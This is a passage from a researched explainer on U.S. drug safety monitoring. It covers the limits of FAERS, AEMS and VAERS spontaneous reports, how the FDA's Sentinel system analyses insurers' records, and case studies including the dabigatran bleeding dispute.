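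De also lists media attention and class action lawsuits. Lawyers can submit reports themselves, and a client who joins a lawsuit has a reason to report an event that happened years earlier. Zantac, a heartburn drug, had 356,186 reports when Lakhan examined the most frequently reported products. In 2020 the FDA had asked companies to stop selling it because of a contaminant that may cause cancer, and tens of thousands of former users sued. Litigation and publicity probably explain many of these reports. Some claimants may have been harmed, but the number of reports cannot show how many.

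Duplicate reports also inflate the counts. The woman with liver failure might call the manufacturer while her doctor files a report through MedWatch, and a lawyer might later report the same illness. If she took two suspected drugs, both manufacturers might send reports. FDA staff try to match such records but miss some. If 10 of the 40 reports in the earlier example were duplicates, removing them would lower the ratio from 5 to about 3.8.

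Many reports are also incomplete or contradictory. On AEMS's first day, 38.5% of its reports lacked the patient's age and 12.4% lacked the patient's sex. De describes a report with inetetamab, a breast cancer drug, in the narrative but inotuzumab, a leukemia drug, in the drug name field. The brand name Acidex appeared on reports about two different stomach medicines. Software that counts only the structured fields will assign some harms to the wrong drug.

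These faults limit statistical comparisons more than the reading of individual cases. A single case can still persuade reviewers if it is described in detail. Getting that detail takes thorough follow-up, which for most reports is the manufacturer's job.

### What happened after 603 signals

The 2007 Act that required the FDA to create Sentinel also required it to screen its adverse event database every two weeks and publish a quarterly list of potential signals. Congress dropped the two-week interval in 2016 but kept the regular screening and the list, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

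The FDA's list for January to March 2026 has 20 entries. By June 4 the agency had decided that two needed no action and was still evaluating the other 18. They ranged from severe skin reactions with several cancer drugs to low phosphate with Injectafer, an effect that trials had measured years earlier.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, followed such lists over a longer period. Between 2008 and 2019 the FDA published 603 potential signals, and by December 2021 it had resolved 413 of them. It took regulatory action on 322 of the resolved signals, or 78.0%, and no action on the other 91. Nearly all of the actions included a label change, and 59 signals led to a safety announcement or another public communication.

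These results show that spontaneous reports have practical consequences, but not that 78% of the suspected harms were real. The FDA may add a possible side effect to a label as a precaution, before it is certain that the drug causes it. The 78% figure is also a poor measure of the accuracy of raw statistical alerts, because FDA staff published only signals they had already decided deserved an evaluation.

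To check the FDA's decisions against other evidence, the researchers examined the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, of which the agency had resolved 76. They found relevant published research for 57. At least one study supported the FDA's action in 17 of those 57 cases (29.8%). Sentinel had published relevant assessments for only four of the 76 resolved signals, and none of those assessments supported the agency's action.

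A decision can be right without published support. Of the 1,712 publications the search found, 70.2% described single patients or small groups of patients, and these share the limits of spontaneous reports. For many signals, nobody had published a study that could confirm the risk. The researchers acknowledged that the FDA may also have used evidence it did not release. That evidence could include the sponsor's trial data, so an outsider cannot tell how far a label change rested on the manufacturer's own analysis.

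### From quarterly files to AEMS

Until 2025 the FDA released new FAERS data quarterly. That year it switched to daily publication, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, argued that people "should not have to wait months" for safety information, BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* reported.

The FDA introduced AEMS on March 11, 2026, to replace seven databases in two stages. The first stage covered FAERS, two databases for animal drugs and animal foods, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The FDA planned to add the databases for medical devices, for human foods and dietary supplements, and for tobacco products by the end of May. Together, the seven databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expected to save $120 million over five years, nearly two-thirds of their running cost for that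 period.

"Replace" overstates the change in some cases. The FDA manages VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the FDA's announcement promised only to display VAERS data in AEMS. For drugs, Lakhan describes AEMS as a new interface to FAERS, which still holds the reports. Users no longer need to download and process large files, but on launch day the dashboard could not rank drugs by their number of reports, so Lakhan had to use a separate FDA data service.

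The FDA appears to have completed only part of the May stage, in which AEMS was supposed to replace MAUDE, the old device database. On May 11 it announced changes to the codes that companies use in device reports, to prepare for the move, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, describes the device data as already transferred. But The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published on July 15, still drew June's reports from MAUDE, and in July the FDA's own page still described AEMS as a system that the agency "is implementing". Device reports may well have been available in AEMS by then, but the FDA had not retired MAUDE.

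AEMS changes what happens to a report after it reaches the FDA, but does little about the earlier steps, where companies have the most influence. Morgan Lewis notes that companies' reporting duties remain the same. A case that a call center wrongly rejects will still be missing from AEMS, as it was from FAERS. AEMS will also handle submissions from whistleblowers, which could help an employee tell the FDA about suppressed reports, though the agency already accepted such information through other channels.

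Faster publication gives outsiders more independence. A researcher or a patient group can look for a pattern within days, without waiting for the FDA or the manufacturer to mention it. But more people will also read unverified reports. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected that people would draw wrong conclusions from raw data and that safety reporting "should not be a crowdsourcing proposition" (Al-Faruque, 2026, in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*). CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how the agency would check the credibility of reports it publishes in real time.

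The old quarterly files also contained unverified reports, so the difference is speed and ease of use. Speed could matter because of the publicity effect described earlier. A cluster of reports can now become news within days, and the news can prompt more reports, which seem to confirm the original cluster. The dashboard warns that reports do not prove that a drug caused an event and cannot show how often events occur, but people who see only a screenshot of a rising graph may not see this warning.

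### Death reports after COVID-19 vaccination

The hardest dispute about such reports concerns vaccines. VAERS dates from 1990 and, like FAERS, accepts unverified reports from anyone. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, health workers who gave the vaccines had to report every death after vaccination that they knew of, whatever they thought had caused it.

With so many people vaccinated, some were certain to die soon afterward by coincidence. If 200 million people with an annual death rate of 1% receive one dose of a harmless vaccine, about 38,000 will die within a week. A large number of reported deaths therefore cannot by itself show that a vaccine kills, or rule out that it caused a small number of deaths.

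Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, had earlier called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made" and cited VAERS reports as evidence. He has also complained that the country lacks a working surveillance system, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*. VAERS misses any injury that nobody reports, which gives his complaint some basis but also makes the database weak evidence that one vaccine is deadlier than another.

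Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines, resigned in 2025 after trying to keep Kennedy's team from gaining full access to VAERS. Marks told the Associated Press that he feared they would overwrite or erase the data. Kennedy was a cabinet secretary, and his own department ran the database.

In November 2025 Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, told FDA staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children. He based this on a staff review of 96 deaths reported between 2021 and 2024, and argued that the reviewers had been cautious and the real number was higher. The following month, 12 former FDA commissioners objected in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that earlier FDA reviewers had examined the reports and reached different conclusions, and they opposed the stricter vaccine rules Prasad wanted.

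Prasad's argument was stronger than one based on a raw count, because it relied on a review of individual cases. In rare cases, mRNA vaccines can inflame the heart muscle, especially in young men and teenage boys. An autopsy that found this inflammation soon after vaccination, and no sign of infection, would be serious evidence. But the memo gave no ages, medical histories or autopsy findings, so outside experts could not check the 10 cases or see why the new reviewers disagreed with the earlier ones. VAERS also could not show whether vaccinated children died more often than similar unvaccinated children, because, like FAERS, it has no denominator.

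## The Sentinel System: studying drugs through insurers' records

Insurers' records show how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports do not. Through Sentinel, the FDA sends computer programs to the organizations that hold these records rather than gathering the records in one place.

### From the FDA's question to a pooled answer

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new diabetes drug causes more pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, than an older one. The work proceeds as follows, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025):

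1. Each data partner, usually an insurer, has already converted its records to a shared format, the Sentinel Common Data Model. One insurer might store a patient's sex as M or F and another as 1 or 2, but in the shared format both use the same values.
2. FDA scientists choose the question and the study design, and send them to the Sentinel Operations Center, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute runs under contract.
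3. The center adapts a standard program to the study by specifying the drugs, the diagnosis codes and the length of follow-up, and sends it to the partners.
4. Each partner runs the program on its own data and keeps the patient records.
5. The partners return summary results, such as the numbers of patients and cases in each group. The center combines them and reports to the FDA.

The FDA calls the combination of this main database and the standard programs Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA).

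The common data model keeps the original diagnosis and drug codes. It also records when each member's coverage began and ended, because the absence of a claim is informative only while the member is covered. If a member had coverage all year and the insurer received no hospital claim, the member probably did not stay in a hospital.

Whenever partners refresh their data, they run a program that checks more than 900 parameters and lists errors and oddities for them to review. Desai, Matheny and colleagues (2021) warned in *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* that converting data to a common format can itself cause omissions and errors.

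This arrangement protects patients' privacy and lets insurers keep control of valuable data. But FDA staff cannot browse the records when a result looks odd. They have to design another analysis and send it out.

### The data partners and their other customers

Four of the partners are national insurers or their research arms: Aetna (part of CVS Health), Carelon Research (part of Elevance Health), Humana, and Optum (part of UnitedHealth Group). The Sentinel Initiative also lists five regional branches of Kaiser Permanente, two smaller health organizations, and two universities that handle government insurance records. Duke manages data from Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Vanderbilt manages Tennessee's Medicaid data.

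Some of these organizations also do business with drug companies. Optum licenses health data to them, and both Optum and Carelon Research conduct studies for them. HealthVerity, TriNetX and Merative, which supply Sentinel with additional data, sell access to health records, and drug companies are among their main customers. i3 Drug Safety, the contractor that Bayer hired to study Trasylol, belonged to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company.

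Manufacturers, as well as the FDA, have used Sentinel's tools and data format, according to DIA's *FDA's Sentinel System Strategies for Expansion and Transformation* (2019). Sentinel's partners have also worked with a program through which companies can commission safety studies. The program belongs to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA.

These ties probably do little to bias individual results. The FDA chooses the question, several partners run the same program, and a partner would have to alter its data to protect a customer's drug. The FDA's dependence on these organizations for access is a greater weakness, because Sentinel has no patient records of its own to fall back on if a large partner leaves or raises its price.

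As of April 2024, the main database contained 371 million patient identifiers with both medical and drug coverage. That exceeds the U.S. population, partly because a person who changes insurers may receive a new identifier, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Snapshot Database Statistics*. The number of people accruing new data, then 128.7 million, is a better measure of Sentinel's current reach. It has since risen to 138.7 million, according to the initiative's *Key Database Statistics*.

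The April 2024 database covered 1.3 billion person-years, an average of about three and a half years per identifier. That is long enough to study harms that appear within weeks or months, but too short for many cancers. If a patient changes insurers before a tumor appears, the old insurer's records will not include the diagnosis, and the new insurer's records may not show that the patient took the drug.

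### A comparison of two blood thinners

*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used Sentinel to compare rivaroxaban (Xarelto) with apixaban (Eliquis). Doctors prescribe both to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Both drugs reduce the risk of clots but can cause serious bleeding. No randomized trial had compared the two directly in these patients. The research team included David Graham, who led the Kaiser study of Vioxx.

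Five data partners contributed records of patients aged 21 to 64. The study included only new users, meaning people who had taken no blood thinner in the previous six months. They also needed insurance coverage throughout that period so that the analysts could see their earlier diagnoses and prescriptions. Including long-term users would have skewed the sample toward patients who tolerated the drug best, because many of those who bled in the first weeks would already have stopped treatment.

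Apixaban served as the active comparator, meaning an alternative treatment for the same condition. People who take a blood thinner differ in many ways from people who don't, including that a doctor decided they needed one. Comparing users of two blood thinners removes much of that difference. However, the result shows only how rivaroxaban compares with apixaban, not how much bleeding either drug causes compared with no treatment.

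Some differences between the groups remained. About 4.6% of rivaroxaban users had chronic kidney failure, compared with 8.3% of apixaban users. Kidney failure makes bleeding more likely, so without adjustment this difference would have made rivaroxaban look safer than it was.

The researchers therefore calculated each patient's propensity score, the probability that someone with the same recorded characteristics would receive rivaroxaban rather than apixaban. They used the scores to weight the patients. For example, if 20 of 100 patients with kidney failure receive rivaroxaban and 80 receive apixaban, each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each of the 80 a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Both groups then count as 100 patients. In the actual study, weighting brought the shares of patients with chronic kidney failure in the two groups to 6.8% and 7.0%.

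Follow-up began the day after the first prescription and ended when the patient had the event under study, stopped or switched treatment, lost coverage or died, or when the data ran out. Median follow-up was only 62 days. The researchers estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur among the people still under observation in each group. A hazard ratio of 2 means events occur at twice the rate in one group as in the other.

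| Outcome | Rivaroxaban: cases (rate per 1,000 person-years) | Apixaban: cases (rate per 1,000 person-years) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bleeding outside the skull | 224 (11.6) | 204 (6.4) | 1.91 (1.56 to 2.34) |
| Stomach or bowel bleeding, included in the row above | 191 (10.0) | 174 (5.4) | 1.92 (1.54 to 2.39) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 34 (1.8) | 35 (1.1) | 1.63 (0.99 to 2.70) |
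| Stroke caused by a clot | 78 (4.1) | 124 (3.9) | 1.05 (0.77 to 1.44) |

Rivaroxaban users had nearly twice the rate of major bleeding outside the skull and about the same rate of stroke. The extra bleeding amounted to about five cases per 1,000 person-years, or one for roughly every 190 patients treated for a year.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers left the year of treatment out of the propensity score, although rivaroxaban reached the market before apixaban. In the weighted data, 37% of the rivaroxaban users had started before 2016, compared with 13% of the apixaban users. Changes in medical care, or the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, could therefore explain part of the difference, but they would need a very large effect to explain all of it.

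Adjustment can change a result substantially. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* (Williamson, Wyss and colleagues, 2023) describes a Sentinel project on kidney injury in 21,343 Medicare patients with osteoarthritis who had started either anti-inflammatory painkillers or opioids. The raw figures showed 24 more cases per 1,000 patients within six months with the anti-inflammatory drugs than with opioids. After adjustment, the estimate fell to 5 more per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 27 fewer to 38 more, which was too imprecise to rule out a substantial risk.

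Analysts also have to choose a method of adjustment, and could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer. Williamson and colleagues tested eight methods on simulated outcomes before applying the best one to the real data. Bradley and colleagues decided how to handle patients with extreme weights before they saw how the choice affected the hazard ratios.

### How many cases a study needs

A well-designed study can still miss a harm if it includes too few cases. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed is roughly

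4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The figure 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a doubled risk, ln 2 is 0.693 and the formula gives about 65 cases across the two groups.

If the comparison drug has a background rate of 2 cases per 1,000 person-years, a drug that doubles the risk will have a rate of 4. With 1,000 person-years in each group, that makes six cases in total, so collecting 65 cases takes about 11,000 person-years per group. Judging by the numbers of cases and the rates, the blood thinner patients contributed about four months each on average, so 11,000 person-years would require about 33,000 new users of each drug.

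Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. To detect a 50% increase in risk, researchers need about 190 cases, or 38,000 person-years per group at the same background rate. Rare harms also require more data. With a background rate of 1 per 100,000 person-years, detecting even a doubled risk takes more than two million person-years per group. Few new drugs have that many users in their first years on the market. For very rare conditions, a few well-documented spontaneous reports may therefore be more useful than Sentinel.

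The study also had low power to detect an added risk of bleeding inside the skull. It had only 69 cases, and detecting a hazard ratio of 1.63 with 80% power takes about 130. The confidence interval just includes 1, so the result is compatible with no added risk, but it is also compatible with a large one.

### When diagnosis codes are wrong

Insurers' records can also contain cases that never happened. A doctor may enter the code for a disease while testing for it, and the tests may come back negative. Suppose the true rates are 2 cases per 1,000 person-years for a drug and 1 for the comparison drug, a ratio of 2. If false codes add 1 case per 1,000 person-years to each group, the records will show rates of 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5.

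The false codes make the harmful drug look safer than it is, even though they affect both groups equally. They also make the harm harder to detect, raising the amount of data the study would need for 80% power from about 22,000 person-years per group to about 38,000.

If the codes instead miss half of the true cases in both groups, the ratio stays at 2, but the study has only half as many cases. Errors that differ between the groups can make the ratio too high or too low. For example, doctors who know of a warning about a new drug may test its users more often and find mild cases that they would miss in other patients.

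Researchers can check codes against patients' medical charts to find the positive predictive value, the share of coded cases that the charts confirm. Earlier checks of the definitions that Bradley and colleagues used had found values of 88% to 95% for strokes and 89% to 97% for bleeding. If 10% of the apixaban group's major bleeds were false, and false codes were equally frequent in the rivaroxaban group, removing them would raise the ratio of the two groups' bleeding rates only from 1.8 to 1.9. But Bradley and colleagues had modified the bleeding definition and converted it to the newer diagnosis codes, so the earlier checks may not apply exactly.

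### Repeated checks as data arrive

Waiting for enough cases can delay a warning, so Sentinel's programs can repeat a comparison each time new data arrive, a method called sequential monitoring. Analysts continue until the results either suggest a harm that deserves action or indicate that no further action is needed.

Repeated testing increases the risk of a false alarm. If a drug is harmless, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting otherwise. Testing the accumulating data five times at even intervals raises that chance to about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, analysts can set a stricter level of about 1.6% for each test, but they then need somewhat stronger evidence to confirm a real harm.

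The programs can repeat a comparison of two drugs or a self-controlled analysis, which compares the same patients at different times. If 30 patients have a seizure in the two weeks after a dose and 10 have one in a later two-week period, the rate is three times as high just after the dose. Lasting differences between people, such as their genes, cannot explain this, because both periods include the same people. The self-controlled design works well for sudden harms soon after treatment but poorly for harms that develop slowly.

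The FDA has tried sequential monitoring on COVID-19 treatments. The project produced a master protocol for later studies, and the Sentinel Operations Center concluded that its data and programs were well suited to the method.

### Scanning for harms that nobody suspected

The methods described so far all start with a suspected harm. TreeScan, a free program that Sentinel adopted in 2019, searches a wide range of diagnoses at once. It arranges diagnosis codes in a tree, with blurred vision and double vision as separate entries under vision disorders, which in turn fall under eye diseases. At every level, the program compares the number of new diagnoses after people start a drug with the number expected if the drug had no effect.

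In Racoosin's example, no single vision diagnosis was common enough to stand out, but a scan that combined related codes could detect the excess across the group.

Testing 1,000 branches separately at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms for a harmless drug. To limit these, the program simulates many sets of data in which the drug has no effect and records the strongest excess on any branch in each set. It raises an alert only if an excess in the real data is stronger than nearly all of the recorded ones.

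In 2022, FDA staff tested the method on three drugs, leaving out cancers and pregnancy outcomes:

- For semaglutide (Ozempic), the alerts included nausea, diarrhea and constipation, which were known side effects. They also included obesity and sleep apnea, which many patients probably had before treatment.
- For the migraine drug erenumab, they included constipation, pneumonia, COVID-19 and a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels. Reviewers examined individual patients' histories for the last of these and found little reason to suspect the drug.
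- For filgrastim-sndz, which raises the number of white blood cells, most of the alerts concerned muscle and bone symptoms. The FDA took no further action.

The FDA then made the scans part of its routine safety work and applied them to five more widely used products. The results largely matched what clinical trials had shown. Two scans produced statistically significant alerts that the agency pursued as possible new safety signals. After a preliminary review, it decided that the available information did not justify a full evaluation and closed both.

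Any screening tool will raise some false alarms, so the two alerts that came to nothing do not discredit the method. The scans also picked up semaglutide's known effects on digestion, so they can detect common harms. But by the FDA's own account, they had not yet led it to a confirmed new harm. The agency's summary does not name the two drugs or the suspected harms, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was right to close the cases. The scans also start late, because they need many patients. The FDA required at least 25,000 new users for the pilots, and semaglutide had been on the market for more than four years when it was scanned.

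### What claims leave out

Test results are the largest gap in claims data. In April 2024, only 73.2 million of the 371 million identifiers had at least one laboratory result. Claims also tend to lack blood pressure, weight, smoking habits and medicines bought without a prescription. These gaps are a common reason the FDA decides that ARIA cannot answer a question.

Sentinel's data are also weak on deaths outside a hospital, because an insurer may learn only that a member's coverage has ended. Sentinel has reduced this gap by linking Medicare and Medicaid data and the records of some people with private insurance to the National Death Index, a file of death records. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of records with a cause of death rose from 4.2 million to nearly 82.4 million.

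Electronic health records contain many of the missing clinical details, but most do not show care that a patient received from another health system, so a heart attack treated across town may be absent. Desai, Matheny and colleagues therefore argued that Sentinel needed health records linked to the same patients' insurance claims, which would show where and when they received care. Congress had already required the FDA to bring in health records for at least 10 million people.

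Sentinel now has linked records for more than 25 million people. HealthVerity and TriNetX supply over 21 million of these. The other 4.5 million come from four academic institutions: Mass General Brigham, Duke, Vanderbilt and Kaiser Permanente Washington. Researchers there can study doctors' notes with few restrictions and use software to extract information such as whether a patient smokes.

The linked records are meant to let researchers use test results and notes to confirm that a patient really had the disease, and adjust for differences that claims do not record. Researchers can also study a smaller group with detailed records and use the results to correct a much larger study based on claims. Desai, Ball and colleagues write in *Integrating Human and Artificial Intelligence for Robust Postmarketing Safety Surveillance Systems* that the FDA has made health records and generative AI a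 priority for Sentinel.

The linked records are more detailed than the claims data but somewhat less independent. Most of them belong to companies that sell data to drug manufacturers, while much of the claims data comes from government programs and from insurers whose main business is health coverage.

### A trial run with the linked records

Desai, Weberpals and colleagues tested the linked records on a question that researchers had considered impossible to answer with claims alone (*Strengthening inferential studies in the FDA Sentinel initiative*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They examined whether SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, increase the risk of acute pancreatitis compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drugs.

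HealthVerity and TriNetX had records of about 812,000 people who had started one of these drugs, according to the fuller results that Desai, Weberpals and colleagues (2025) posted. Only 97,119, or 12%, met all the study's conditions, which included six months of earlier insurance coverage and at least one recent entry in a health record.

To identify pancreatitis, the researchers started with diagnosis codes. A computer model then used test results and doctors' notes from within seven days of the diagnosis to estimate the probability that each case was real. At HealthVerity, which supplied three-quarters of the patients, few patients had notes and the radiology reports that the model relied on were missing, so the researchers had to use a version of the model without notes.

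Desai and colleagues compared the risk of pancreatitis in patients taking SGLT2 inhibitors with the risk in patients taking DPP-4 inhibitors. When they kept patients in their original group even if treatment later stopped or changed, the hazard ratio for SGLT2 inhibitors was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.07. When they counted only the time patients stayed on their first drug, the ratio was 0.84 (0.58 to 1.22). Both results are evidence against a large increase in risk compared with DPP-4 inhibitors. But the labels of DPP-4 inhibitors already warn of pancreatitis, so the study does not show that SGLT2 inhibitors are free of the risk.

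The health records made almost no difference to the adjustment for confounding. When the researchers adjusted for more than 130 variables from claims, the main hazard ratio was 0.85. It was still 0.85 after they added six variables from health records, including blood sugar and body mass index.

The claims may already have captured the important differences between the groups. The health records also lacked results for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, for about 70% of the HealthVerity patients and half of the TriNetX patients. The researchers filled in the missing values with predictions from each patient's other information, did this 20 times, and combined the results. Values predicted mostly from claims can add little to the claims themselves. The study shows that the FDA can run such an analysis on linked records, but gives little evidence that the records improve the adjustment.

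### What outsiders can check

The FDA publishes the results of all ARIA analyses and the program code for those that estimate a drug's effect. Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel posted results from 221 analyses in 93 studies on its website and added 39 program packages to its public code library. The standard programs and the common data model's specifications are also public. Researchers have published 264 scientific papers from the wider initiative since 2009, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

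However, the FDA withholds details of some studies at an early stage, and it has blacked out the suspected harm in an entry for hormonal contraceptives on its list of safety signals examined with Sentinel. Journal articles can also take years to appear. Bradley and colleagues finished their analyses in August 2023, but their article on blood thinners was not published until April 2026.

Outsiders can check the code for mistakes, but they can rerun it only on their own data, because the patient records stay with the partners. A drug company that disputes a result can buy similar data from a commercial supplier and repeat the study, but few patient groups could afford to.

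## Dabigatran and rotavirus vaccine: one alarm answered, one risk confirmed

While Sentinel was still a pilot, the FDA used it to check two suspicions. One was that dabigatran (Pradaxa), a new blood thinner, caused more bleeding than the older drug warfarin. The other was that a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants, could block the bowel. The FDA's studies largely cleared dabigatran, although the first analysis was wrong about bleeding in the stomach and bowel. The studies also confirmed the vaccine's risk and showed that it was very small.

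### A flood of bleeding reports

Doctors had prescribed warfarin for decades to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. Too little leaves patients at risk of stroke and too much makes them bleed, so they need regular blood tests and dose changes. The German company Boehringer Ingelheim sold dabigatran in fixed doses that didn't require these tests.

The FDA approved dabigatran in October 2010 based on one large trial, RE-LY, which randomly assigned patients to dabigatran or warfarin. At 150 mg twice a day, the main dose the FDA approved, dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin users, but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

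Reports of serious and fatal bleeding followed within months. The FDA expected some, but received them at an unusually high rate, higher than for warfarin, according to *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, by three FDA officials (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013). In 2011 the agency received reports of 542 deaths among dabigatran users and 72 among warfarin users, according to *Dabigatran*, an investigation for *The BMJ* (Cohen, 2014).

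FDA reviewers read the cases and found no new risk factors and little sign that doctors were misusing the drug. Perhaps doctors were more likely to report bleeding with a new drug than with a familiar one. But dabigatran might also have been more dangerous in ordinary care than in the trial, where 17% of the patients were over 80. In Boehringer's marketing data, 30% of users were 80 or older.

### The first comparison with warfarin

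The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to get a denominator. One of Mini-Sentinel's standard programs counted new users of each drug, the days they took it, and their diagnoses of bleeding in the gut or brain, in records through 2011. The main analysis included about 10,600 new users of dabigatran.

The rate of gut bleeding was 1.6 cases per 100,000 days with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin, according to a summary by Britain's National Health Service, *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*. That is about 6 and 13 cases per 1,000 person-years. Bleeding in the brain was also less common with dabigatran.

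The FDA announced the result in November 2012 and did not change its advice to doctors. In March 2013, Southworth and colleagues called the reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting" (quoted in NEJM Journal Watch, 2013). They believed attention to the new drug had distorted the comparison with warfarin.

The analysis had two large weaknesses, which the officials acknowledged. It did not adjust for differences between the two groups, and nobody checked the diagnoses against detailed medical records. MM+M (2013) reported that the FDA had already begun two fuller studies that would adjust for confounding.

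Adjustment mattered because doctors tended to give dabigatran to younger patients with healthier kidneys, as Medicare records later showed. Suppose that warfarin users under 75 have 10 gut bleeds per 1,000 person-years and older users have 40, and that dabigatran raises both rates by 28%. If 80% of dabigatran users but only 30% of warfarin users are under 75, the overall rates will be about 20 with dabigatran and 31 with warfarin, so dabigatran will appear to cause a third fewer bleeds even though it causes more in both age groups.

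### What the Medicare study changed

In May 2014 the FDA released results from a much larger study it had done with the agency that runs Medicare. The study covered people aged 65 or older with atrial fibrillation who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and December 2012. The researchers used propensity scores to match 67,207 dabigatran users with the same number of similar warfarin users. They stopped following patients who went more than three days without their drug, so follow-up averaged a little over three months.

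| Outcome | Dabigatran: rate per 1,000 person-years | Warfarin: rate per 1,000 person-years | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke caused by a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.46) |
| Major gut bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14 to 1.44) |
| Heart attack | 15.7 | 16.9 | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08) |
| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |

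The study supported the earlier finding on brain bleeding but reversed the one on gut bleeding. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, dabigatran users had about eight more major gut bleeds than warfarin users, but six fewer bleeds inside the skull, three fewer strokes and five fewer deaths. The overall rate of major bleeding was almost the same with both drugs, so the study again found no large excess of the kind the spontaneous reports seemed to show. The FDA kept the label as it was.

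The extra gut bleeding occurred mainly in the oldest patients. Dabigatran raised the risk in women aged 75 or older and men aged 85 or older. It more than doubled the risk in women aged 85 or older, who also had no reduction in deaths. Among all patients on the 150 mg dose, the hazard ratio for gut bleeding was 1.51. Hernandez and colleagues found a ratio of 1.85 in a separate analysis of Medicare data, according to I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014).

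Without laboratory results, the researchers could not tell how well doctors had adjusted the warfarin doses. Poor control of warfarin may account for some of dabigatran's advantage in preventing strokes. That advantage would still be real for patients whose warfarin treatment was no better than average.

The FDA suggested that Mini-Sentinel and the Medicare study might disagree about gut bleeding because a third of the dabigatran users in Mini-Sentinel were 65 or younger. Age probably explains only part of the gap. Among Medicare patients aged 65 to 74, the hazard ratio was 0.83 for men and 0.99 for women, while Mini-Sentinel found a halved rate. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a later study of Sentinel data matched 25,289 dabigatran users with similar warfarin users and found no difference in bleeding outside the skull. Mini-Sentinel's lack of adjustment for differences between patients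 is therefore the more likely explanation.

### Whether the first result reassured too early

Ilke Sipahi and two colleagues at Acibadem University in Istanbul criticized the Mini-Sentinel result in November 2013, six months before the FDA released the Medicare study. They combined the randomized trials comparing the two drugs and found that dabigatran raised the risk of gut bleeding by 41% (confidence interval 28% to 55%). Sipahi concluded that "observational studies are not reliable" (Cardiovascular Business' *Meta-analysis contradicts FDA's findings on dabigatran*).

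The criticism of the gut bleeding result was correct. RE-LY had already found the opposite, and an unadjusted count was a poor reason to doubt a randomized trial. But Sipahi's general conclusion went too far, because the Medicare study was also observational and it found a 28% increase, close to the trials' estimate.

The FDA had been open about the limits of its first analysis, and doctors could read about the extra gut bleeding in RE-LY's published results. Even so, the agency took 18 months to correct the misleading figure. The delay mattered most for very old patients, whose doctors might otherwise have been more cautious about gut bleeding.

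Leaving the alarm unanswered could also have done harm. From 2011 doctors could prescribe rivaroxaban instead, and during a later FDA study they prescribed it two to three times as often as dabigatran. The study found substantially more bleeding with rivaroxaban. David Graham and his FDA colleagues suggested that the many reports about dabigatran may have given doctors a mistaken impression of its risks, according to MDedge. They had no direct evidence of why doctors chose rivaroxaban more often.

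### The blood-level analyses that regulators did not see

The FDA's studies compared dabigatran, as doctors were using it, with warfarin, so they could not show whether using dabigatran differently would have been safer. Boehringer had studied that question but did not disclose some of its analyses.

The RE-LY investigators had measured dabigatran in patients' blood and found that concentrations varied about fivefold among people on the same dose. At a meeting in September 2010, the cardiologist Darren McGuire, an outside adviser to the FDA, called this variation "awfully big" for a drug used without routine blood tests, but the agency did not pursue the point.

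Cohen obtained company documents that had come out in American lawsuits, which Boehringer settled for $650 million, and records from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. They describe two analyses:

- A draft paper of August 2011, led by a Boehringer employee, suggested that there was an optimal range of concentrations. Blood tests could identify patients outside it, and changing their doses could improve the balance of benefit and risk. The version published in 2013 reported the fivefold variation but concluded that fixed doses, chosen with the patient's characteristics in mind, suited most people.
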